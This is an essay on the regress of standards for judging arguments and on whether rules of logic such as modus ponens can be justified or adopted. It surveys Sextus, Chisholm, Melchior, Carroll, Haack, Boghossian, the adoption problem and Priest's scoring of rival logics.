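# Judging the standards by which we judge arguments: the regress problem and attempts to get started anyway

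## Why judging an argument seems to need a prior standard

Someone who makes an argument offers one or more statements, the premises, in support of another, the conclusion. To call the argument good is, among other things, to hold that the premises support the conclusion. Anyone who holds this relies on a standard, meaning a rule, criterion or habit for judging such support, even if they have never put it into words. People's standards differ, and some are bad, so it is natural to ask what justifies a given standard. The answer will be another argument, which somebody then has to judge by some standard. The regress of standards is the worry that this never ends. Greek sceptics knew a version of the problem, epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief) still argue over it, and engineers who train language models to rate arguments now face it too.

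Suppose Anna reasons that Peter will be late today because he has been late every day this week. Ben agrees about the past week, but he rejects all inductive arguments, which go from observed cases to unobserved ones, so he denies that Peter's record gives anybody a reason to expect anything about today. Guido Melchior (2024), in *Meta-regresses and the limits of persuasive argumentation*, uses a case like this to distinguish disagreement about whether the facts support a conclusion from disagreement about the facts themselves.

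Anna replies that her argument is inductive and that inductive arguments are usually good, so hers is good. But the step from "usually" to "this one" is itself inductive, and Ben is no more persuaded by it than he was by the original argument. If she replaces "usually" with "always", the step becomes deductive, meaning that true premises would guarantee the conclusion. Ben accepts that step but rejects the premise that inductive arguments are always good. Anna then defends her "usually" argument by saying that arguments from what is usual to a single case mostly turn out well. Ben asks what "mostly" has to do with this case.

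Most disagreements about whether a premise supports a conclusion end before they reach the regress. If Anna infers from the wet street that it has been raining, Ben may agree that it is reasonable to infer the best explanation of what one sees, and doubt only that rain is the best explanation here. Since they share a standard, they can look for evidence of another explanation, such as a street-cleaning lorry. The regress threatens when they disagree about the standard itself.

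### The sceptics' exits

Sextus Empiricus, in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, describes five "modes", or patterns of argument, that sceptics used to lead people to suspend judgment. He probably lived in the second or third century CE and belonged to the Pyrrhonian school. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* explains that this school questioned whether belief is rational, whereas modern sceptics question whether knowledge is possible. Two of the modes raise doubts by claiming that people disagree about everything and that how a thing appears depends on who is looking and what else is around it. The other three counter attempts to resolve those doubts.

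The University of Athens' *The Pyrrhonians* includes a translation of the argument that whatever someone offers to make a claim convincing needs something else to make it convincing in turn, and so on, "so that we have no point from which to begin". Someone may stop the regress by assuming a starting point, but then an opponent may assume the opposite with equal right. Or the supporting reason may depend on the claim it should support, in which case neither can establish the other. Anna faces the same problem. She can keep giving further reasons, defend induction by induction, or simply insist on her standard, but Ben can insist on his too.

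Philosophers often call this set of bad options Agrippa's trilemma. Melchior reports wide agreement among epistemologists that it fails to prove that nobody is justified in believing anything, but they agree much less about where it fails. Aikin (2008), in *Three Objections to the Epistemic Theory of Argument Rebutted*, presents it as a conflict between principles that all seem right: a justified belief needs a further reason behind it, that reason must itself be justified, and no infinite chain of reasons justifies anything. Foundationalists answer that some reasons need no support from further inference, such as the belief that one has a headache or that 2 + 2 = 4. Coherentists deny that justification has to pass from one reason to the next, since it may come from how well a whole body of beliefs fits together. Infinitists hold that an endless chain of reasons can justify a belief. Reliabilists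 say a belief needs no further reason if it comes from a reliable source under the right conditions, such as eyesight in good light. Each school in effect defends one of the trilemma's options.

### Chisholm's wheel

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm gave the puzzle its best-known modern form in *The Problem of the Criterion* (1982), beginning from a passage in Montaigne. We need a procedure to tell true appearances from false ones. To know that the procedure is good, we must know that it sorts them correctly, and to know that, we must already know which appearances are true. The ancient name for this circle is the diallelus, or wheel.

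Chisholm explains it with a pile of apples, a figure he takes from Descartes. Sorting good apples from bad ones is easy, because we know how each sort looks, feels and tastes. With beliefs we have no such method at the outset. Methods also come in good and bad, so we would need a method for choosing methods, and then one for choosing that. He reduces the matter to two questions:

- A: What do we know?
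- B: How are we to decide whether we know?

Anyone who sorts things into good and bad, including arguments, faces two questions: which ones are good, and how does one tell? The sceptic holds that nobody can answer either question without first answering the other, and so nobody can answer either.

Chisholm calls people who begin with an answer to B methodists. His examples are John Locke and David Hume, who started from the criterion that a credible belief must bear some relation to sense experience, and judged particular beliefs by it. Chisholm objects that adopting such a broad criterion is arbitrary when no reason has yet been given for it. He adds that Hume's use of it ruled out good beliefs along with bad ones, leaving knowledge of present sensations and little else. Chisholm sides with the particularists, who begin with an answer to A. Thomas Reid and G. E. Moore were sure they knew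 many particular things, and they counted it against a theory if it implied that they did not. Moore, for example, was sure that he had a hand. Particularists then work from such cases to general criteria. Chisholm says Aristotle did this when he fitted the rules of the syllogism to inferences he could already see to be good or bad.

Chisholm admits that this convinces nobody who rejects the starting point, because "we can deal with the problem only by begging the question". He thinks the sceptic does the same by assuming that neither question can be answered independently of the other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* reports Robert Amico's complaint that Chisholm gives no independent reason to prefer particularism. Chisholm replied that particularism, unlike the other two positions, at least lets one produce a reasonable account of knowledge. He also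 held that the problem has no solution. Other philosophers think his list of responses is too short. Andrew Cling counts eight non-sceptical responses, and several authors favour reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting cases and criteria to each other until they fit.

Amico's complaint seems fair, and it is more serious for arguments than for Moore's claim to have a hand. Almost everyone accepts Moore's claim, but Ben does not accept Anna's claim that the argument about Peter is good. A convinced astrologer could also follow Chisholm's procedure faithfully, fitting rules of inference to a stock of horoscopes that he "knows" to be accurate.

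### Melchior's argument about persuasion

Melchior distinguishes two regresses. In the first, people argue for their premises, then for the premises of that argument, and so on. In the second, "vertical" regress, they argue that an argument is rational, then that this further argument is rational, and so on. Anna and Ben face the vertical regress. Melchior argues that persuading people by argument usually requires agreement about which arguments are rational, and that argument cannot produce this agreement unless some already exists.

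Melchior calls an argument rational if the truth of its premises would support its conclusion in an appropriate way. The premises need not be true, and Melchior takes no stand on which arguments meet this definition. A speaker persuades someone by argument by presenting an argument that the person understands and that leads them to believe the conclusion, rather than by having them take the speaker's word for it.

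Then come the two characters:

- A *subjectively rational speaker* presents an argument only if she believes that it is rational.
- A *subjectively rational hearer* is both open-minded and unprejudiced. He is open-minded in that, whenever he believes the premises of an argument put to him and believes that it is rational, he believes the conclusion because of it. He is unprejudiced in that, if he fails to believe any premise, or fails to believe that the argument is rational, he does not believe the conclusion because of it.

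Both people live up to their own standards, which may be dreadful ones.

It follows that if Anna and Ben fit these descriptions and disagree about whether her argument is rational, she will not persuade him with it. She can offer a meta-argument, an argument that her original argument is rational. But the definitions also cover meta-arguments, so Ben will accept this one only if he believes its premises and believes that it is rational. If he does not, she can defend it with a further argument, and so on. She can therefore persuade him only if some such chain contains an argument that he takes to be rational without her having argued him into it. Continuing the chain forever would not help, since on Melchior's view the regress merely results from the lack of common ground. An argument for its own rationality would not help either, because a hearer who doubts the argument will not be persuaded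 by its conclusion about itself.

This result depends on several assumptions. The two people agree about the premises of the original argument, both have at least implicit views about which arguments are rational, and nobody accepts on trust that an argument is rational. The hearer has no defeater, meaning no other evidence that would make it reasonable to resist a conclusion he would otherwise accept. Belief is all or nothing, though Melchior expects similar results for degrees of confidence. Melchior also assumes that real people mostly behave like the two characters, and acknowledges that this is an empirical guess.

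The result is therefore close to true by definition, and the important question is how closely actual hearers resemble the defined one. The resemblance looks weak in one respect. Melchior's stricter wording requires Ben to believe that the crucial argument is rational before he meets it. But a student who sees a proof by contradiction for the first time may have no earlier opinion of such proofs, and may need to go through this one to see that it works. Melchior's looser wording allows for this, because it requires only that the belief not come from the speaker's persuading him. It also makes the result less bleak. Anna may be unable to argue Ben into a new standard, but she can show him examples until he acquires one, and Melchior allows that people change minds by showing as well as by arguing.

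### Arguing about standards all the same

Daniel Cohen, in *Evaluating arguments and making meta-arguments* (2001), starts from the opposite end, with the principle that part of reasoning rationally is reasoning about rationality. He takes an old mathematical trick as his example. Let *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, so that *a* = *b*. Then

*a*² = *ab*
*a*² − *b*² = *ab* − *b*²
(*a* + *b*)(*a* − *b*) = *b*(*a* − *b*)

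Dividing both sides by *a* − *b* gives *a* + *b* = *b*, so *a* = 0, and since *a* = 1, it follows that 1 = 0. The mistake is the division, because *a* − *b* is zero. Cohen thinks that a listener who cannot find the mistake and has run out of objections may still reasonably refuse to accept the conclusion, using a meta-argument: the proof seems cogent, but cogent arguments do not lead to unreasonable conclusions, so there must be something wrong with it.

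This move is always available, so it is easy to abuse. Cohen judges its use by how settled the question already is. Nobody needs to reopen whether 1 = 0, but it is less rational to use the move to protect a weakly held belief from a strong argument. He also thinks people seldom need to go up a level at all. A good argument for a claim already explains why one should accept it, so there is normally no point in asking whether good reasons are a good reason to accept something. People go up a level when somebody objects or a doubt remains.

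None of this contradicts Melchior, because, as Cohen observes, the person making such a meta-argument is usually also its audience. The listener already knows that 1 is not 0 and counts this against the proof, which is a small-scale example of Chisholm's particularism.

In *Empathy, Open-Mindedness and Virtue in Argumentation*, Jonathan Caravello (2018) asks how one should treat people who actually reject one's basic norms. Classical and intuitionist logicians, for example, disagree about which arguments are valid because only classical logicians accept the step from "it is not the case that not-P" to "P". Caravello defines a dogmatist as someone who thinks it proper to keep asserting or relying on their own foundational norms in front of a person known to reject them. He calls this irrational because it shows a failure of cognitive empathy, the capacity to simulate another person's perspective.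 On his account, a good argument is one that would persuade an open-minded, sincere and creative arguer, and open-mindedness lies between dogmatism and scepticism.

This fits Melchior's result rather well as practical advice. If Anna can succeed only by finding something that Ben already takes to be a good argument, she should learn how he sees things. But it is more open to objection as a theory of good arguments. Caravello criticises the logician Gillian Russell for basing logic on theoretical virtues such as elegance, arguing that people will disagree about which features are virtues and how to weigh them. People can also disagree about whether open-mindedness is a virtue and how much weight to give it.

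### What the regress threatens, and what it leaves alone

Someone who wants to "establish" a standard may want to persuade a person who disagrees, to be justified in relying on the standard, or just to judge arguments correctly. The regress affects these aims very differently. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* distinguishes the first two as dialectical and epistemic showing. Showing something dialectically means giving an argument that a particular audience takes to be sound, whereas showing it epistemically requires only a good argument with justified premises.

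Melchior's result concerns only persuasion. Anna may know that Peter has been late all week, and know that this supports her prediction, and still fail to persuade Ben. The regress also threatens her justification if justification requires her to have a justified belief about her standard before she may use it. Chisholm denies that knowledge has any such requirement, and cites Spinoza's point that one can know something without knowing that one knows it.

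Correct judgment needs even less. Aikin discusses an objection by the argumentation theorist Levi, who asked why, if arguments need criteria, there should not also be "criteria for the criteria". Aikin answers by separating the correct principles from our conceptions of them. He argues that disagreement over the conceptions shows only that we have work to do in finding the correct principles, not that there are none. He also thinks that people exaggerate the disagreement, since epistemologists argue about how experience justifies beliefs but hardly ever about whether it does. This reply defends the possibility of judging well, but it doesn't give the parties to a dispute a way to tell which of them is doing so.

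Using a standard is also different from believing a statement of it. A child who knows that the match is off if it rains, and who sees rain, concludes that the match is off, using a rule of logic that she could not state or defend. If using a rule required first accepting a sentence that describes it, she would need another rule to get from that sentence to the conclusion, which is the regress in Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. Melchior too grants that people mostly follow their views about arguments out of habit, and offers a variant of the definitions for unreflective people, which requires only that they not believe the argument is bad.

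Sextus had already allowed for something like this. He distinguished the standards people use to convince themselves of what is real from standards of action, by which they do some things and not others. The sceptic suspends judgment about the first kind but lives by the second, following appearances, hunger and thirst, inherited customs and the skills of a trade, because, as Sextus says in the University of Athens' translation, "we are not able to be utterly inactive". So people can still reason despite the regress, which begins when someone asks why they should reason in this way rather than another.

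### Kinds of circle, and whether they matter

People who try to answer that question tend to argue in circles, and there are different kinds of circle. A premise-circular argument has its own conclusion among its premises. This is usually a defect, but Caravello discusses an exception from the philosopher Roy Sorensen. The argument's premise is that not every deductive argument moves from the general to the particular, and its conclusion is the same sentence. This is itself a deductive argument that doesn't move from the general to the particular, so it is arguably a good one.

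A rule-circular argument uses a rule to conclude that the same rule is good, without stating the rule as a premise. Take modus ponens, the rule that leads from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q". Someone might argue that if the usual account of the word "if" is right, then modus ponens never leads from truth to falsehood; that the usual account is right; and that modus ponens therefore never leads from truth to falsehood. The last step applies modus ponens. Caravello concludes that such an argument may be harmless in itself, but that it is unreasonable to expect it to persuade anyone who rejects the rule.

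An argument is epistemically circular when we have to rely on the source of belief it defends to know that its premises are true. William Alston, who introduced the term in this sense, imagined someone defending sense perception by its track record. The person lists many beliefs formed by looking, notes that each was true, and concludes that perception is reliable. The conclusion isn't among the premises, but the only way to find out that those beliefs were true is to look again. Alston argued that nobody can show any of our basic sources of belief, including memory and reasoning, to be reliable without relying on that source at some point.

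Internalists and externalists disagree about whether an argument of this last kind can justify its conclusion. Internalists hold that a reasoner needs access to whatever justifies a belief. Externalists deny this, and the best-known externalist view, reliabilism, holds that a belief is justified if it has a sufficiently reliable source. On that view, if perception and induction are reliable, the premises of the track-record argument are justified and so is its conclusion, even if the person making the argument had no prior assurance that either is reliable. Richard Fumerton finds this absurd: "You cannot use perception to justify the reliability of perception!" He takes the fact that externalism allows this as a reason to think externalism is false.

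The obvious repair is to require that people know a source is reliable before they can gain knowledge from it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this leads back to the wheel, because knowing that a source is reliable requires first knowing that some of the beliefs it yields are true. A different source might confirm those beliefs, but it would need checking too, and we don't have infinitely many sources. The encyclopedia suggests that most philosophers, if they had to choose, would probably rather accept that knowledge comes too easily than that we have none.

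Even those who make that choice can still distinguish between circular defences. They can ask what the defender assumed, whether the check could have gone against the standard, and whether a bad standard would also have passed. Alston's track-record argument relies on perception throughout. The check could still fail, because perceptions can conflict. An oar, for example, looks bent in the water and straight out of it. But a sense that misled people in the same way every time would also pass.

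## Using a rule of deduction to defend that rule

Deduction ought to be easier to defend than perception. We can tell that "B" follows from "A" and "if A then B" without observing anything, and hardly anybody doubts it. If a rule-circular argument can support any standard, it should be able to support modus ponens, the rule that permits this inference.

### Carroll's tortoise

In Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise said to Achilles* (1895), the Tortoise has Achilles write down a fragment of Euclid:

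- A: Any two things that both equal a third thing also equal one another.
- B: These two sides of a triangle both equal some third thing.
- Z: These two sides equal one another.

The Tortoise accepts premises A and B, but not that the conclusion Z must be true if they are, and he challenges Achilles to force him by logic to accept Z. Achilles asks him to grant C, which says that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C and asks why he must now accept Z. Achilles answers that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise has him write this down as D and grants that too, but then they need E for the same reason. When the narrator returns some months later, the notebook is nearly full. The Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps and says there are several million to come.

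Nobody published a reply in Carroll's lifetime, according to Abeles and Moktefi's (2017) introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, though philosophers of logic now treat the piece as a classic. The argument from A and B to Z was valid before Achilles added C. The Tortoise accepts every statement of the rule that Achilles offers him but never applies the rule. Adding C therefore doesn't help, because getting from A, B and C to Z takes another step of the kind he declines to make.

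So the regress of standards has to stop at something people do, but the dialogue doesn't show what they should do. If the Tortoise had habitually inferred "A" from "B" and "if A then B", the notebook would have been just as useless for breaking the habit.

### The truth-table defence and its double

Someone who has given up on persuading tortoises may still want to know why modus ponens is a good rule. The usual answer appeals to the meaning of "if". Introductory logic gives the word a simplified meaning by means of a truth table, which settles whether "if A then B" is true from whether its parts are:

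| A | B | if A then B |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

"A" and "if A then B" are both true only in the top row, and there "B" is true as well. Written out as an argument, the defence goes like this:

1. Suppose that "A" and "if A then B" are true.
2. By the truth table, if "A" and "if A then B" are true, then "B" is true.
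3. So "B" is true. *(modus ponens, from 1 and 2)*

Line 3 uses the rule that the argument is meant to defend. Susan Haack (1976), in *The Justification of Deduction*, argued that deduction therefore has much the same trouble as induction, which philosophers had long thought was alone in needing a justification and lacking one. Achille Varzi, in a review of her book *Deviant Logic, Fuzzy Logic*, sets out her argument line by line. She does not complain that the defence assumes its conclusion, since the conclusion is not among its premises. Her complaint is that a bad rule can have the same kind of defence. She calls her bad rule "modus morons": from "B" and "if A then B", infer "A". Anyone who concludes that it must have rained, because rain makes the street wet and the street is wet, has used it and forgotten about the street-cleaning lorry. Its defence runs:

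1. Suppose that "B" and "if A then B" are true.
2. Then, if "B" is true, "if A then B" is true.
3. By the truth table, if "A" is true, then if "B" is true, "if A then B" is true.
4. So "A" is true. *(modus morons, from 2 and 3)*

Line 2 is safe because we already supposed in line 1 that "if A then B" is true. Line 3 is safe because the table makes "if A then B" true whenever "B" is. Only line 4 is wrong, because it infers the first half of line 3, an "if" statement, from line 3 and its second half, line 2. We could object that this doesn't follow, but a person who reasons by modus morons thinks it does, and has as much right to object to line 3 of the other defence.

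Each defence uses the rule to test itself, and neither rule could have failed that test. Modus morons does fail better tests. The third row of the table, read in the ordinary way, refutes it, since "B" and "if A then B" are true there and "A" is false. The rule also lets us prove contradictory claims. "If the moon is made of cheese, then 2 + 2 = 4" is true by the table, because its second half is true. Since 2 + 2 = 4, modus morons yields that the moon is made of cheese. By the same reasoning, it also yields that the moon is not made of cheese.

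In *Deviant Rules*, Sascha Bloch, Martin Pleitz and two colleagues also deny that the rules are on a par. They use methods from natural deduction, a style of logic built on rules of inference rather than axioms. In her response, *The Grounds of Logic*, Haack protests that she never thought modus morons was a good rule, which is why she gave it that name. Her protest is fair, because her point was that the truth-table defence cannot distinguish the two rules. The cheese argument does distinguish them, but it is a different argument. It persuades only people who object to accepting both a sentence and its negation. It also counts only against rules that let you prove everything, and the rules logicians disagree about do not.

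One could try to avoid the circularity by defending deduction with induction. According to Varzi, Haack thinks this defence is too weak, because a rule's good record in the cases examined would not show that it never leads from truth to falsehood. Huber (2017), in *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction*, replies that one cannot sensibly ask whether a logic is justified before saying what one wants it for. He argues that a deductively valid argument justifies induction relative to one aim, and that an inductively strong argument justifies deduction relative to another. Since the aims differ, he holds that neither justification is circular. But he does not claim to have justified the two together, so the proposal does not help someone who doubts both.

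### Explaining a rule to people who already accept it

Michael Dummett had tried to resolve the problem in a 1973 paper by distinguishing two purposes of argument. A "suasive" argument is meant to persuade someone who doubts the conclusion. An "explanatory" argument is for people who already believe the conclusion and want to know why it is true. For example, a physicist who explains why the sky is blue isn't trying to convince anyone that it is, so she can rely on facts that she would not accept if the sky were green. Dummett thought that induction needs a suasive argument, because the doubts about it are serious, whereas deduction needs only an explanatory one. On this view, the truth-table defence can explain why modus ponens is valid even though it uses modus ponens.

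This gives up less than it may seem to, because if Melchior is right about persuasion, no argument could convince a determined doubter to accept modus ponens anyway.

Haack replied in 1982. According to Varzi, she argued that already believing in deduction is not enough to justify it, since otherwise any belief that everyone held would be justified. She argued that people also need to be persuaded, so a circular explanation is not enough either, or else modus morons would be justified too. Varzi adds that an explanatory defence would work equally well for classical logic, the standard textbook system, and for the rival systems logicians have proposed in its place.

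Haack's reply to Dummett seems stronger on justification than on explanation. The defence of modus ponens may well explain why that rule preserves truth, while the defence of modus morons can't, because modus morons doesn't preserve truth. But only someone who can already tell a valid rule from an invalid one can see which defence is the explanation, so Dummett's distinction doesn't help us choose between rules.

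### Rules one may use blindly

Paul Boghossian accepts that nobody has a justification for modus ponens before using it. In a 2003 paper, "Blind Reasoning", he asks why people who use it are nonetheless not irresponsible. He answers that certain rules help to constitute a concept. Part of having the concept *if* is being willing to infer by modus ponens, so a person who was unwilling would lack the concept and couldn't even ask whether modus ponens is valid. He concludes that we may use such a rule "blindly", without first having a reason to think it good. This argument doesn't extend to modus morons, because that rule plays no part in what "if" means.

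This would separate the two rules, but it seems to let in others. In 1960 Arthur Prior invented the connective "tonk" and gave it two rules:

- From "A", infer "A tonk B".
- From "A tonk B", infer "B".

If a word's meaning could justify the rules of inference that give it that meaning, we could infer anything from anything. We would only need to define a word "tonk" by two rules: from A, infer "A tonk B", and from "A tonk B", infer B. We could then infer "snow is white tonk pigs can fly" from "snow is white", and from that infer "pigs can fly".

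Boghossian therefore restricts the licence to concepts that are not defective. He and Crispin Wright later treat tonk as no great threat in *Kripke, Quine, the ‘Adoption Problem’ and the Empirical Conception of Logic* (2024). They suggest that the word arguably expresses no concept, because nobody could coherently follow its rules. They also suggest that "if" and "all", or something very like them, are arguably indispensable for any but the most elementary thought.

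That rules out tonk, but there are milder cases. Dummett's example was "Boche", an old insult for Germans. Its users inferred "he is a Boche" from "he is German", and "he is cruel" from "he is a Boche". They followed these rules without difficulty and understood each other. The concept is defective because the inference is bad, and we have to judge the inference by some other standard to find that out. So the restriction to concepts in good standing brings back part of the question that blind use was meant to avoid.

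Timothy Williamson attacks the idea from the other side, by denying that understanding "if" requires one to accept modus ponens. His best-known witness is the logician Vann McGee, who published apparent counterexamples to the rule in 1985. Before the American presidential election of 1980, polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with John Anderson, another Republican, a distant third. People had good reason to believe two things:

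- If a Republican wins, then if Reagan does not win, Anderson will.
- A Republican will win.

By modus ponens it follows that if Reagan does not win, Anderson will. But that was not reasonable to believe, because Carter was the likely winner if Reagan lost. Whether or not McGee was right to blame the rule, he plainly knew what "if" means. Boghossian and Wright mention a similar case for "all", which Paolo Casalegno came up with and Williamson defends. Somebody might look at a tray and judge correctly that all the biscuits on it are chocolate fingers, without being disposed to infer anything about a particular biscuit from a statement of that form.

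McGee still accepted modus ponens for simple cases, where neither part of the "if" statement contains another "if". So Boghossian could say that understanding "if" requires accepting modus ponens only in those cases. He would then need to explain why accepting it is required there but optional elsewhere, and it's not obvious that the meaning of "if" provides a reason.

Wright's own proposal, from 2004, relies on the presuppositions of inquiry rather than on what words mean. Every inquiry takes some things for granted. Wright argues that one is entitled to trust such a presupposition without evidence if there is no sufficient reason to think it false and any attempt to justify it would rest on further presuppositions no more secure than it is. Modus ponens appears to meet both conditions. Modus morons fails the first, since it can be used to prove that the moon is made of cheese. However,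 if two logicians follow different rules and neither would recognise a defect in their own, each seems entitled to the rule they follow.

### Telling someone a rule

In each of these defences, the defender already uses the rule. For standards to improve, people must also be able to adopt rules they don't yet use. Saul Kripke argued in lectures in 1974 that people can't adopt certain rules by learning that the rules are correct and then following them. Romina Padró, who now publishes as Romina Birman, developed the argument and named it the adoption problem.

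One example is universal instantiation, the rule that leads from "all Fs are G" to "this F is G". Fairbank and Hlobil (2025), in *The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic*, retell it as a dialogue with a reasonable and cooperative person who lacks the rule. He believes that all ravens are black. You show him a closed box with a raven inside and ask whether this raven is black, and he doesn't know. You then tell him that every universal statement implies each of its instances. He believes you but still doesn't know whether the raven is black. To apply what you told him, he would have to go from "every universal statement implies its instances" to "*this* universal statement implies its instances", and that step requires universal instantiation, the rule he lacks.

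If he could already do it, he wouldn't have needed to be told. The argument is about what he can rationally do because he accepts the principle. A blow to the head might start him making the inference, but he wouldn't be making it because he had learned that it is correct. Padró thinks modus ponens raises the same difficulty, because a rule normally has the form "if you have premises like these, you may infer a conclusion like that", and applying a rule of that form takes modus ponens.

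Fairbank and Hlobil turn the problem into four claims that cannot all be true:

1. To adopt a rule rationally is to begin inferring by it, having been unable to before, in virtue of accepting it.
2. This takes an inference from the statement of the rule to the case at hand, and then the inference that the rule permits, which depends on it.
3. For some rules, the inference from the statement to the case is already an inference by that very rule.
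4. It is possible to adopt any logical rule rationally.

Philosophers have rejected each of the four claims. Suki Finn denies that every rule can be adopted, holding that modus ponens and universal instantiation cannot, though people can use them to adopt other rules. Devitt and Roberts (2023), in *Changing Our Logic*, regard inference as a skill, which nobody acquires just by accepting a statement about it. On their view, as Fairbank and Hlobil describe it, the man with the raven needs a coach to tell him what to infer and when, until he can do it alone. Williamson similarly describes the change as gradually developing new dispositions. On such views, a change of habit is rational if the person had good reason to accept the rule, however the habit then came about.

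The claim that reading off a rule takes logic also has critics. Corine Besson thinks reading off a rule takes only the ability to recognise two patterns as the same. Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021), in *How to Adopt a Logic*, say the regress does not arise for the rules that matter in debates about revising logic, because anyone who speaks a language with structured sentences can already put particular words into a general pattern and reason with conditionals. On their view, the man in the story is unlike anyone who has ever considered changing their logic.

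Boghossian and Wright hold that a person can follow a rule without first inferring from it what to do. They imagine a tennis player who decides to come to the net after her first serve and stay back after her second. She can act on this policy all afternoon without deducing what to do on each point. If every inference needed another inference to authorise it, nobody would ever finish one, which is the regress Achilles faces in Lewis Carroll's story.

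They then replace the original problem with one they consider more serious. Padró's character Harry understands "all" in a way that doesn't commit him to inferring instances. Suppose somebody states universal instantiation to him. Any statement of it must use "all" or an equivalent, and he will understand that word as he did before, so the statement can't lead him to anything new. If his understanding of "all" did already support the step, he would be discovering a commitment he had all along, like someone who notices that if Ann is taller than Bea and Bea is taller than Cath, then Ann must be taller than Cath, because "taller than" is transitive. He doesn't freely adopt a rule in either case. They argue that the same holds for every logical word whose rules nobody can state without using that word or an equivalent.

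William Nava's *Adopting an Inference Rule* (2025) replies by starting from how people learn rules. It describes Irene, a chess beginner who knows the statement of how a knight moves but has to work out each move from it: this square is empty, it is two steps up and one to the right, so I can go there. At this stage she reaches the right answers without being able to use the rule, which for Nava means making the transition in a single mental step. After enough repetitions, she just sees where the knight can go. She acquired this ability by following the statement, without needing to have the ability beforehand.

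Nava also works out which other rules such a learner uses. Suppose somebody is learning to infer "Gingerface isn't a dog" from "Gingerface is a cat" and "Gingerface isn't both a cat and a dog". She applies the general statement of the rule to these sentences (universal instantiation) and converts phrases like "the negation of 'A'" into "'not-A'". She infers from each premise that the premise is true, and joins the two claims with "and". She then uses modus ponens to infer that "Gingerface isn't a dog" is true, and from this she infers that Gingerface isn't a dog. She uses six basic rules in all, counting the step from a sentence to the claim that it is true and the reverse step as two. Nava argues that a learner can do without the full version of any of these rules if she has some restricted version of it, and that no particular restricted version is essential. He concludes that every familiar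 rule of logic can be adopted.

On this account, telling things to a Harry who had no form of instantiation at all still wouldn't help him. *Change of Logic and the Adoption Problem* (2025), a master's thesis from Amsterdam, holds that such a person lacks a concept and can acquire it by taking part in an activity that uses it. The thesis borrows the activity from the logician Jaakko Hintikka, who explained words like "all" through a game of seeking and finding. One player maintains that all the ravens are black, the other looks for one that isn't, and the first must defend the claim for whichever raven the other brings back. Someone who has played this for a while knows how "all ravens are black" applies to a particular raven. Melchior allowed for this kind of persuasion, which works by showing rather than by argument.

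Mariela Rubin (2025), in *Indicative Conditionals and the Adoption Problem*, argues that because modus ponens is unadoptable, a correct logic for ordinary "if" sentences must count it as valid. That seems too quick. If nobody can acquire modus ponens from scratch, everybody who reasons must start with some form of it, but that form could still have exceptions of the kind McGee's example is meant to show.

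### Giving up a rule

Cohnitz and Nicolai observe that most real proposals to change logic would drop or restrict a rule rather than add one. W. V. O. Quine held in 1951 that any statement, even a logical law, could be revised if doing so would improve our overall theory of the world. Hilary Putnam later proposed giving up the distributive law, which leads from "P, and either Q or R" to "either P and Q, or P and R", because he thought this would remove certain oddities of quantum mechanics. Kripke (2024), in *The Question of Logic*, the published form of his 1974 argument, rejects the comparison between revising logic and revising a scientific hypothesis, because people need logical principles to formulate and evaluate any hypothesis.

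Boghossian and Wright turn this into an argument about evidence. Suppose an experiment contradicts a theory, and a critic blames a rule R that physicists used to derive the prediction. To have any case against R, the critic must show that the false prediction follows from the theory by the accepted rules. If showing this also requires R, then the more she doubts R, the less reason she has to think there was a problem.

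Joshua Schechter objected to them that if a witness testifies "I am unreliable", we can conclude that he is unreliable without trusting him. If he is reliable, what he says is true, so he is unreliable in either case. They answer that the cases differ because many things could be responsible for the failed prediction. If R is sound, the fault must lie with some other part of the theory, so assuming that R is sound does not lead to the conclusion that it is unsound.

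The difficulty does not affect every rule. A logician can usually write R as an explicit "if" statement, add it to the theory as an assumption, and derive the prediction using only modus ponens and universal instantiation, the substitution of particular cases into general patterns. Such a test could refute the distributive law, but it could not refute modus ponens or universal instantiation outright, because the test itself relies on them. Boghossian and Wright allow that evidence might restrict even these two rules, but they think some unrestricted form will always survive, because a restricted rule is still a general one that permits the conclusion whenever its conditions hold. They admit that this leaves open how anyone knows these rules to be sound. It establishes that nobody can reason without them, but an indispensable rule could still be wrong in some cases.

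### Choosing a logic by its merits

Williamson and Graham Priest both propose to choose a logic much as scientists choose a theory. One compares the candidates for fit with the data, simplicity, power and so on, and prefers the best overall. Priest represents this as a weighted sum. If *μ*₁(*T*), *μ*₂(*T*), … are the scores of a theory *T* on the various criteria, and *w*₁, *w*₂, … are the weights of the criteria, the theory's overall merit is

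*ρ*(*T*) = *w*₁*μ*₁(*T*) + *w*₂*μ*₂(*T*) + … + *wₙμₙ*(*T*)

and one should accept the theory with the highest total. People then bring their reasoning into line with the winner. "How else could one be rational about the matter?" he asks, in a passage that Fairbank and Hlobil quote.

Unlike the truth-table defence, this procedure can go against the view of the person who carries it out. But scoring a candidate logic requires working out what it implies, which itself takes a logic. Fairbank and Hlobil call this the background-logic problem. They separate it from the adoption problem because it concerns identifying the correct logic rather than learning to use it. The case of modus ponens shows that the choice of background logic can greatly affect the result.

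Let L be the sentence "This sentence is not true". It seems obvious that a sentence is true exactly when things are as it says. This principle implies that L is true if and only if L is not true. L is either true or not true, and in either case it follows that it is both. By the truth table, an "if" statement with a false first half is true, so since L is not true, "if L is true, then 1 = 0" is true. But L is also true, so by modus ponens, 1 = 0.

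Like Cohen's listener, everybody agrees that something has gone wrong, but they disagree about where. Defenders of classical logic, Williamson among them, keep the rules and restrict the principle about truth. Priest keeps the principle and accepts that L is both true and not true. In his Logic of Paradox a sentence can be both true and false, and modus ponens fails for the truth-table "if". "L is true" is both true and false, so "If L is true, then 1 = 0" is true because its first half is false. Both premises are therefore true, but "1 = 0" is only false. (Priest uses a different, stronger "if" for which the rule holds.) The truth-table defence of modus ponens therefore assumed both modus ponens and that no sentence is both true and false.

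Now let somebody score the two packages from 0 to 10 on three criteria of equal weight. The numbers are invented.

| Package | Keeps the truth principle | Power | Avoids absurd consequences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical logic, restricted truth principle | 4 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Logic of Paradox, full truth principle, with consequences drawn by the Logic of Paradox | 10 | 6 | 9 | 25 |
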